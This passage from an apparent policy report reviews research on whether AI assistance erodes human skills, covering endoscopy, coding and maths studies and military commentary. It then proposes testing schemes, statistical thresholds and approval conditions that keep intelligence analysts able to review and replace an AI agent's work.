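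The clinics' patients and workload also changed over those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come in. Detection rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good quarter.

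Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. This adds to the doubt, because we would expect lower rates both with and without AI if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who sees several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

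Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. If so, the doctors were making less effort. Patients would still be worse off, but the doctors could probably recover faster than if they had lost the ability.

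Two later publications found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori is an author of both this study and the Polish one, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the different results.

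| Endoscopists | What they looked for | Found without AI, before | Found without AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69. The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest decline, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian data are less informative about the inexperienced group, because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

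*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a single Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients between 2021 and 2023, detection without AI did not decline over time. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved.

The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout one phase and then lost it altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. People who expect to have the AI back the next day may take less care without it, though nobody has tested whether this explains the difference. An office whose agent is down every few days would resemble the Polish clinics more than the Norwegian ones. A few months with AI may make experienced staff less careful when they work without it, but there is little evidence so far that they lose the underlying skill. None of these studies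 shows what effect ten years of use would have.

### Learning with AI help

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is much stronger, because researchers have assigned learners at random to work with or without it. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Another group used an AI tutor designed to support learning, which largely removed the harm according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, though Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as partial.

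In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 adults with programming experience to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference (4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%). The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, although all 26 people who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

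The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Reviewing an agent's draft requires much the same ability to spot errors.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the AI to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who delegated everything. But participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may already have been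 keener to learn.

The trial found no significant difference in speed, and it measured how much people learned about one library in about an hour, not their general ability. It therefore supports neither part of the claim, made by some commentators, that the paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber. Goedecke also questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could use GPT-5 for the first part of a short test, then lost access without warning. Everyone had to solve the last three problems unaided.

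| Experiment | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI, because people who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17.

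People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, significantly so in the first and third experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so they had little reason to persist, while an analyst with a deadline and a reputation to protect has more. Those without AI had also just worked through similar problems by themselves, so the experiments are partly a comparison between people who had practised and people who hadn't.

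Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Longer studies are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It relies on differences in how easily AI could do each problem and whether anyone was supervising, rather than on random assignment.

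Not every trial finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, with no detectable loss of skill afterwards and no lasting gain. Shen and Tamkin cite similar work on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not once it was taken away. These consultants didn't get worse, but a manager who looked only at their output might have thought they had learned data science.

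### Why scores with AI are misleading

People's performance with AI can be a poor predictor of their performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by counting discs. AI help improved their play while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among 97 players, those who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). After playing alone, people who had earlier had AI rated their success higher than those who never had it. An agency therefore can't rely on asking its analysts whether they have kept their skills.

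*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help in the middle of the study later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so AI may not have caused the difference. Whatever the cause, scores from the AI phase overestimated what people could do alone afterwards. Similarly, the scores of intelligence analysts working with an agent could rise every year and still overestimate what they could do without it.

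Tests of unaided skill also need supervision. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, even after a clearer warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If analysts could secretly use the agent during a test, the office might miss a decline in their skill.

### What soldiers and officers argue

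Much of the debate in the armed forces rests on argument and experience. Guthrie, in an article for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, fears that staff who use AI to frame problems and generate options will become "validators rather than thinkers". He sees more danger in people giving up the productive struggle through which they learn to reason than in AI malfunctioning. He wants the force to train and defend intellectual rigour deliberately, as a form of force protection, without rejecting AI.

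Guthrie offers no measurements of his own. A commander can see without them whether staff now spend their days approving text they used to write, which is one part of his argument. He separately claims that those staff then lose the ability to reason, and cites the MIT essay study among other sources.

A second article in The Cove imagines the commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of roughly 600 to 1,200 soldiers, who has trained for years alongside an AI agent. The agent could wargame each plan tens of thousands of times, watch for the commander's known blind spots and play the enemy. The article argues that a commander's intuition comes from studying theory, repeated practice, and learning from successes and failures, and that relying on the agent would weaken one or more of these. If the agent then failed in battle, the commander might cope less well, just as people used to satellite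 navigation may struggle with a map and compass.

The commander would, almost by definition, get less practice. How much ability the commander would lose as a result is unknown, and commanders already delegate much of their thinking to their staff. The risk to the staff may be greater. In the article's scenario, the commander trusts a long-serving agent over a young intelligence officer who arrived a few weeks ago. An officer whose commander never asks for a judgement gets no practice in making or defending one, and may never become good at it.

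The experiments described earlier with West Point cadets, Israeli personnel and intelligence analysts don't settle these questions, because none measured how months of working with an agent affect a person's unaided analysis.

### How far the findings carry over to analysis

The studies of skill and learning tested schoolchildren, programmers, online volunteers and doctors. Of their tasks, reading comprehension is probably the closest to intelligence work, but a 13-minute session with short practice texts has little in common with weighing contradictory intelligence reports.

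The biggest difference between these tasks and intelligence analysis is feedback. A participant who got a fraction problem wrong saw the correct answer on the same screen, and a programmer whose code fails usually gets an error message. An analyst who misjudges a foreign army's intentions may wait months for the answer or never get it.

Slow feedback makes a decline harder to notice. A researcher needs about 820 independent examinations before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Busy clinics can supply those from their ordinary records. An analytic office would need senior analysts to grade about 1,640 papers written without the agent, which is about 16 weeks' output for an office that produces 100 a week. Most offices could therefore lose a noticeable amount of skill without being able to prove it from their routine work.

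It also complicates the claim that people learn well from working unaided. If analysts rarely learn whether their forecasts were right, years of forecasting by hand may have taught them less than they believe, and handing over some of it may do little harm to their skill. But other parts of the job give quick feedback. An analyst who searches for a brigade under its old name can learn of the mistake from a colleague within the hour, and an editor will soon point out a missing caveat. The learning trials therefore probably apply better to searching, handling sources and drafting, which the example agent takes over, than to forecasting.

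Shen and Tamkin's trial is the most useful guide to what might happen to a new analyst. Its participants learned the library while trying to complete a task, much as an analyst learns about a region by reading hundreds of reports to answer questions. A recruit whose agent reads the reports instead will probably know less about the region. An agency should plan on that, but it has no basis for applying the 17% figure from either trial to its own staff, because the size of the effect depends on the task, the tool and the length of time.

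The evidence is less clear for experienced analysts. The Norwegian and Japanese results are reassuring, but looking for growths is a single visual skill, and those doctors kept practising it with AI switched on because they still had to operate the camera and inspect the bowel themselves. The example agent takes over whole steps, so an analyst who reviews drafts all year may never plan a search, which is a much bigger loss of practice than any of the endoscopists had.

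### The case that AI can teach

Some trials suggest that AI helps people learn when they do the work and the AI gives feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most of the measures, a large effect. The example agent roughly reverses these roles, since it drafts and the analyst evaluates.

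*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an AI system built for learning and compares it with an ordinary AI assistant. Learners who used the system gained 0.56 standard deviations more, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 1.05. Its advantage over an assistant instructed to act as a teacher was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The system's developers made the comparison themselves and measured only immediate gains. Both results compare one AI system with another, so they can't show that people learn more with AI than without it.

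Less direct support comes from people who used ordinary assistants sparingly. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had asked GPT-5 for hints solved 76% of the final problems and those who asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 77% for people who never had AI. In the disc game, the players who thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns with the AI were the only group to beat people who never had it. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the doubt about Shen and Tamkin's six patterns applies here too.

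The Norwegian trial suggests that people do not necessarily learn from watching a good machine. Pedersen and colleagues expected endoscopists to keep finding more polyps after the AI was removed. While it was on, the software showed inexperienced doctors hundreds of polyps, and their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After it was removed, their rate was not significantly higher than at the start once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the endoscopists.

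### Which skills oversight still requires

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division, because calculators are reliable and always at hand. Liu and colleagues argue, however, that people need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a calculator can do the sums. Their experiments didn't test that claim, but it is reasonable to ask of any skill an agent takes over whether people need it to learn something else.

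An office can let a skill lapse if reviewers don't need it to catch the agent's errors, newcomers don't need it to learn other parts of the job, and the office could manage without it while the agent is down. For the example agent, these conditions divide the skills roughly as follows.

| Skill | Could the office let it lapse? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting citations | Yes | Software can check the format, and analysts could relearn it in a day |
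| Writing database queries from memory | Mostly | Analysts can look up the syntax, but they must still be able to read a query and spot a swapped day and month |
| Condensing reports | Partly | An experienced analyst may lose little, but newcomers get to know the sources by reading them |
| Planning a search | No | A draft may give no sign that the agent skipped a search |
| Judging sources | No | A forged report passes the citation check because the report exists |
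| Knowing what is normal | No | Only someone who knows the railway will question a month without trains |
| Reaching a likelihood unaided | No | A reviewer with no view of their own has nothing to compare with the agent's |

Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction in programming. They expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less, but that people who supervise AI will still need to find faults, read code and understand the concepts behind it. Their quiz didn't test code writing, so their results don't measure how much of that skill people failed to learn. The AI group fell furthest behind the others on finding faults, which supervisors need to do. An office therefore can't assume that its analysts will fail to learn only the skills it can spare.

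Not every analyst needs every skill in the table. One could know the railways and another could know the army's units and their changing names, and many offices already divide knowledge among specialists this way. But the analyst who knows the railways would then have to see the 4th Brigade draft before it went to the customer.

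## Keeping analysts able to work without the agent

A unit that adopts the example agent should decide which skills its analysts must keep, test those skills before introducing the agent, and retest them on a fixed schedule. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the results get worse. No intelligence agency appears to have published a scheme like this for analysts, but airline pilots already work under one.

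### How aviation checks its pilots

Autopilots do much of the flying on airliners, so pilots can get out of practice at flying by hand. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, cites a working group that linked worse manual flying to a lack of practice.

US rules stop pilots from serving if they haven't kept their skills current. LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, an unofficial copy of the rule, says an airline captain must have passed a proficiency check in the same type of aircraft within the past 12 months. The captain must also have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, part of the official code, also requires flying experience within the past 90 days. For some other commercial flights, eCFR's *§ 135.297 Pilot in command* requires captains who fly on instruments to pass a check given by the regulator or an authorised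 check pilot about every six months.

The FAA also advises pilots on what to practise. Its safety alert (FAA, 2022) lists manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall or a bounced landing, and the knowledge behind them, such as how an aircraft performs at high and low altitude. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying together with managing the automation and monitoring the flight. AOPA, a US pilots' association, summarises the advice as using automation to reduce workload while staying able to fly by hand when something goes wrong.

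An analytic unit can copy three features of this system: a list of specific tasks, an examiner from outside the unit, and a link between the result and permission to do the work. The unit should be more careful than aviation about pass marks for individuals. On a test with 10 flawed drafts and a pass mark of 7, an analyst who normally catches 80% of flaws would fail about one time in eight, and one who catches 60% would pass nearly four times in ten. A low score should lead to coaching and a second test before anyone draws conclusions about the analyst.

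### Choosing the skills and testing them first

Four of the skills that reviewers still need suit short, repeatable tests.

| Skill | Test, taken without the agent | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging sources | Weigh the same evidence twice, with different ratings for the sources | The preferred explanation changes when the ratings justify it |
| Forming rival hypotheses | Read a dozen reports and list the possible explanations | The list includes those that senior analysts agreed on beforehand |
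| Stating uncertainty | Give probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite | They add up to 100%, and a reworded version of the problem gets the same answer |
| Spotting a flawed draft | Review drafts with planted flaws, mixed with sound ones | The analyst names the flaw and doesn't send back sound drafts |

Researchers have already written test items for some of these skills. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, used problems with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. In one pair of problems, the credibility ratings favour hypothesis A in the first problem and hypothesis B in the second. Someone who pays attention to credibility will switch hypotheses, unlike someone who only counts the evidence. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts who took the tests were sensitive to credibility, so such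 items are better at revealing a decline in skill than at finding the best analysts.

Analysts' judgments of uncertainty are harder to test because nobody may ever learn the right probability. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, avoided this problem by checking whether people's answers were consistent with one another, such as whether participants chose the hypothesis they had just rated as more likely. Inconsistent answers mean that an analyst has made at least one error, though an analyst can pass this check and still be wrong.

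Analysts' skill may be lower than managers expect even before a unit adopts an agent. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study by Mandel in which only 53% of intelligence analysts were consistent on all eight problems, choosing the hypothesis they had rated more likely. After brief training in probability, 83% were. If a unit didn't measure this before adopting an agent and found 53% a year later, it might wrongly blame the agent.

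Short tests don't show how well an analyst combines these skills, so each analyst should also write at least one full paper without AI before the agent arrives. Senior analysts can grade it without knowing who wrote it or when. Someone has to supervise all the tests to make sure nobody uses AI.

Many units will have missed their chance to take a baseline, since agencies are already reorganising around AI. The NSA, for example, plans a new AI centre that should be fully operational in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). A unit that already uses an agent can still test its analysts now and compare later results with the first ones. It can also compare itself with a similar unit that hasn't received the agent yet, though the two may have differed from the start.

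### Setting the minimum level

The unit can calculate the minimum share of the agent's errors that reviewers must catch from the number of errors its approval allows. Suppose the agent gets 50 of every 1,000 drafts wrong, and the approving official will tolerate 12 wrong drafts per 1,000 reaching customers. Reviewers then have to catch at least 38 of the 50, or 76%. If they catch 80% at the baseline, the unit has a margin of only four percentage points.

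The unit needs a separate minimum standard for work done without the agent, based on what customers would need during an outage. It might decide that at least three in four of the papers its analysts write without the agent must be good enough for senior analysts to accept. If the unit sets both figures before the first retest, managers can't lower them to match a disappointing result.

### How many judgements it takes to detect a fall

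Suppose the unit wants to know if its analysts' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of judgements it needs in each period is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290.

The first bracket reflects the chosen false-alarm rate and power, the second measures how much the two results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the size of the fall.

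In a unit of 12, each analyst would make about 24 of the 290 judgements. At 45 minutes a draft, the judgements would take the unit 218 hours in each period, plus the time to review the sound drafts mixed in. Using 10-minute extracts would reduce the 218 hours to 48, but would leave out flaws that are visible only in a full draft.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. Twenty-four judgements by one analyst aren't fully independent, so the real number could be higher. But testing the same analysts both times removes the effect of lasting differences between them, which reduces the number.

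Most small units can't do this, but they have other options. They can look only for larger falls, since detecting a drop from 80% to 60% takes about 80 judgements in each period. They can share test items with other units, so that five units need only 58 judgements each, although the result describes the group as a whole and could miss a steep fall in one unit. They can also grade each answer from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail, which gets more information from the same number of drafts.

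A small unit can also set a rough alarm threshold. Suppose each of the 12 analysts receives five flawed drafts a quarter, making 60 in all. At the baseline rate they should catch about 48. The unit raises an alarm if they catch 43 or fewer.

| Analysts' true catch rate | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance of at least one alarm in two quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still 80% | 8% | 15% |
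| Fallen to 70% | 66% | 88% |

False alarms are fairly common under this rule, so an alarm should lead to a larger test. The unit should also read the answers that triggered it. If most of the missed flaws are skipped searches, the unit knows what to practise, even with too few cases to measure the decline precisely.

### Ruling out a harder test

A lower score could just mean that the second test was harder. Suppose the unit has two sets of test drafts, and analysts with unchanged skills catch 84% of the flaws in set A and 76% in set B. If everyone takes set A before adoption and set B a year later, the catch rate falls by 8 points even though nobody has lost skill.

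To prevent this, the unit can randomly split its analysts into two groups and have them swap sets. The table shows what a real fall of 10 points would look like.

| | Before adoption | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | Set A: 84% | Set B: 66% |
| Second group | Set B: 76% | Set A: 74% |
| Average | 80% | 70% |

Both sets are used in both periods, so their difference in difficulty cancels out when the averages are compared. The score on each set falls by 10 points. If set B had merely been harder, the two groups would have swapped scores and the average would have stayed at 80%.

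Even with swapping, people often get better at a test by taking it, which could mask a decline in their skill, and analysts may tell each other the answers. Drafts about a foreign army can also get harder to judge as its units change, so each draft needs a frozen copy of the archive. A comparison unit without the agent should take the same sets at the same times. If its scores rise by 4 points through practice while the first unit's stay level, the first unit has probably lost some skill.

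### Comparing ways to keep the skills

No published trial has compared these measures among working analysts over months. The table gives the closest evidence and the time each measure would likely take in an office where a paper takes three hours to write by hand and 45 minutes to review.

| Measure | Nearest evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular unaided work | Learners who practise without AI do better later without it | One paper in ten by hand uses up a tenth of the time the agent saves |
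| Exercises with the agent off | None with analysts, but they also test whether the unit can handle an outage | On those days, about a quarter of the usual number of papers |
| First judgement before the draft | Very little direct evidence | About 10 minutes a paper |
| Structured analytic techniques | Experiments on the best-known one mostly found no improvement in judgement | Perhaps an hour a paper |
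| Tutoring mode that withholds answers | A large school trial, in which a tutor largely removed the harm to learning | Slower work, and the effort of building and testing the mode |
| Protected entry-level work | Trials in which beginners learned less when AI gave them answers | More than two extra hours a paper, plus senior analysts' feedback |

Regular work without the agent is the best first choice for experienced analysts, because it exercises every skill at once and produces papers that customers can use. The unit should choose these papers at random, because analysts would probably pick the easy ones. It should also record which papers the agent helped with. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, has introduced a standard disclosure for AI-generated products, according to Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael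 Baker*. A similar label would let a unit check the quality of aided and unaided papers separately.

Exercises with the agent off add pressure because the whole unit has to manage without it at once. A unit may discover, for example, that only one analyst still knows how to query the rail database. But analysts who know when the agent will return may postpone difficult work until then, so exercises should include a question due before it returns.

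A written first judgement takes little time and leaves a record. Over a year, the unit can compare hundreds of these judgements with the agent's drafts and, where possible, with what happened. If the judgements become shorter and vaguer, analysts may be treating the step as a formality. The step also exercises only some of the skills the job needs, because an analyst can write down a likelihood without planning a search or reading a source.

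In a tutoring mode, the example agent might ask which sources could show a move by road, or point out that the analyst has relied on one informant, while hiding its own likelihood estimate until the analyst has given one. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, hopes for something similar. Edwards quotes him as saying that ideally an agent would be "also helping to train me" as they think through a problem together. The mode would be most useful for new analysts and in exercises, but most people will switch it off under a deadline.

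New analysts need more protection than experienced ones because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. A unit could have recruits do everything by hand at first, then let the agent find reports, and only later let it write drafts. Recruits should move to the next stage when they pass a test of the skill the agent is about to take over. Writing 60 papers by hand in the first six months would take a recruit 135 hours more than reviewing 60 drafts. Managers whose targets count finished papers will be tempted to skip the manual work, so the unit should leave recruits' output out of those targets.

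### Whether structured techniques help

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning more careful, so they seem an obvious way to keep analysts thinking. US intelligence agencies already promote them, but *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improve analysis.

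The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is judged the most likely. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from choosing a favourite hypothesis and looking only for evidence that supports it. Critics object that the method ignores how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it doesn't define "consistent".

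Tests of ACH have been mostly disappointing. Dhami and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or work as they liked. Those who used it were no more accurate, and their probability estimates may have been less coherent. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases with sources of varying reliability. On several measures of consistency, ACH users did no better than people who used no technique. The ACH users also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it supported one of them.

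The layout of the grid may also matter. In an experiment with 161 university students and staff, Dhami and colleagues found less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows, but not with ACH's usual layout. Most of their Dutch analysts showed no confirmation bias, so the technique may address a problem that many analysts don't have.

Some evidence favours structured techniques. Artner and colleagues reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that those using the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The experiments may have missed this benefit because they tested probabilities in short, artificial problems. A broader range is useful to a minister, but it doesn't make the main judgement more accurate, and analysts may have used the techniques on topics that were already more open-ended.

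A unit shouldn't expect Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to preserve its analysts' judgement, but it can reasonably use a simple list of rival hypotheses to let colleagues see their reasoning. The analysts have to write the list themselves, because although a language model can fill in an ACH grid in seconds, an analyst who only approves the grid gets no more practice than one who only approves an AI-written draft.

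### What organisations now require

New US training rules mostly concern how to use AI. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an AI for National Security Curriculum that has to teach staff to use AI systems in line with the rules, and to keep up with the most advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and implications for national security. The curriculum was due by 3 October 2026 but doesn't appear to be public.

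Teaching reviewers about agents' limitations should help them. An analyst who has learned that agents misread empty search results is more likely to question what an agent concludes from one. But that analyst may still be unable to redo the search without the agent, and the memorandum sets no standard for unaided work.

NGA has similar requirements. Every new hire must show skill with AI and data management. Current staff must take new training in both (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*).

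The Department of Defense is making AI a mandatory part of training for its cybersecurity workforce. It is also changing how it hires, and candidates will do the tasks of the job on a practice network, against a strict time limit. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026), Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's office, tells them to "use AI to help you" because otherwise they won't finish in 30 minutes. The department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, so it has good reason to want people who work fast with AI. But a second, shorter part without AI would show what candidates can do on their own, which this test can't.

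In his article for The Cove, Guthrie argues that training should go further and teach staff to test an AI system's assumptions, look for contrary evidence and notice where the system has obscured uncertainty. This would train their judgement, but he suggests no way to measure whether it works.

The closest existing requirement for US analysts is Directive 203's yearly training in tradecraft standards, which covers judgement. An agency could add a supervised test without AI to that training instead of creating a new programme.

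### What a fall in skill should do to the approval

If an official approved the agent because competent people would review its drafts, a fall in their competence removes part of the basis for the approval. In the example, the agent gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of these, 10 reach customers, but if they catch only 70%, 15 do, which is above the limit of 12. The model, tools, data and mission have not changed, so none of the usual technical triggers for a retest would reveal the problem. The approval should therefore list the reviewers' test results as a condition and give the date they expire.

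| Result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| First alarm | Add a second reviewer for drafts that will inform serious decisions, and run a larger test within a month |
| Larger test confirms a fall below the minimum | The official limits the agent to tasks on which the total number of errors stays within the limit, and analysts do more work by hand |
| No recovery after three months | The official suspends the affected uses, in stages |
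| Two retests in a row above the minimum | The official restores the original approval |

At a catch rate of 70%, the agent could make errors in at most 4% of drafts without exceeding the limit (40 × 0.3 = 12 per 1,000). The official could restrict it to types of question on which it has met that standard in testing. Alternatively, a second reviewer could check every draft. If the second reviewer independently caught 70% of the remaining errors, only four or five wrong drafts per 1,000 would get through. But two reviewers who have lost the same skill will tend to miss the same errors, so the unit would also have to test reviewers in pairs.

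The minimum for unaided work has to stay in force even if the agent improves, because the unit still needs to work when the agent is down or an adversary has found a way to deceive it. Managers may argue that a better model makes up for weaker reviewers. If a new model gets only 3% of drafts wrong, reviewers who catch 70% of those let 9 bad drafts per 1,000 through, fewer than at the start. The official could reasonably accept weaker reviewing of routine papers on these grounds, but not a lower minimum for unaided work.

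The manager whose output depends on the agent shouldn't be the person who reports the results. The unit also needs to act early, because suspending the agent returns the work to analysts whose skills have declined. If the minimum is so low that analysts who fall below it can no longer write a sound paper, the official will have no safe option. The minimum should be high enough that the unit can still do the work by hand while its analysts retrain.
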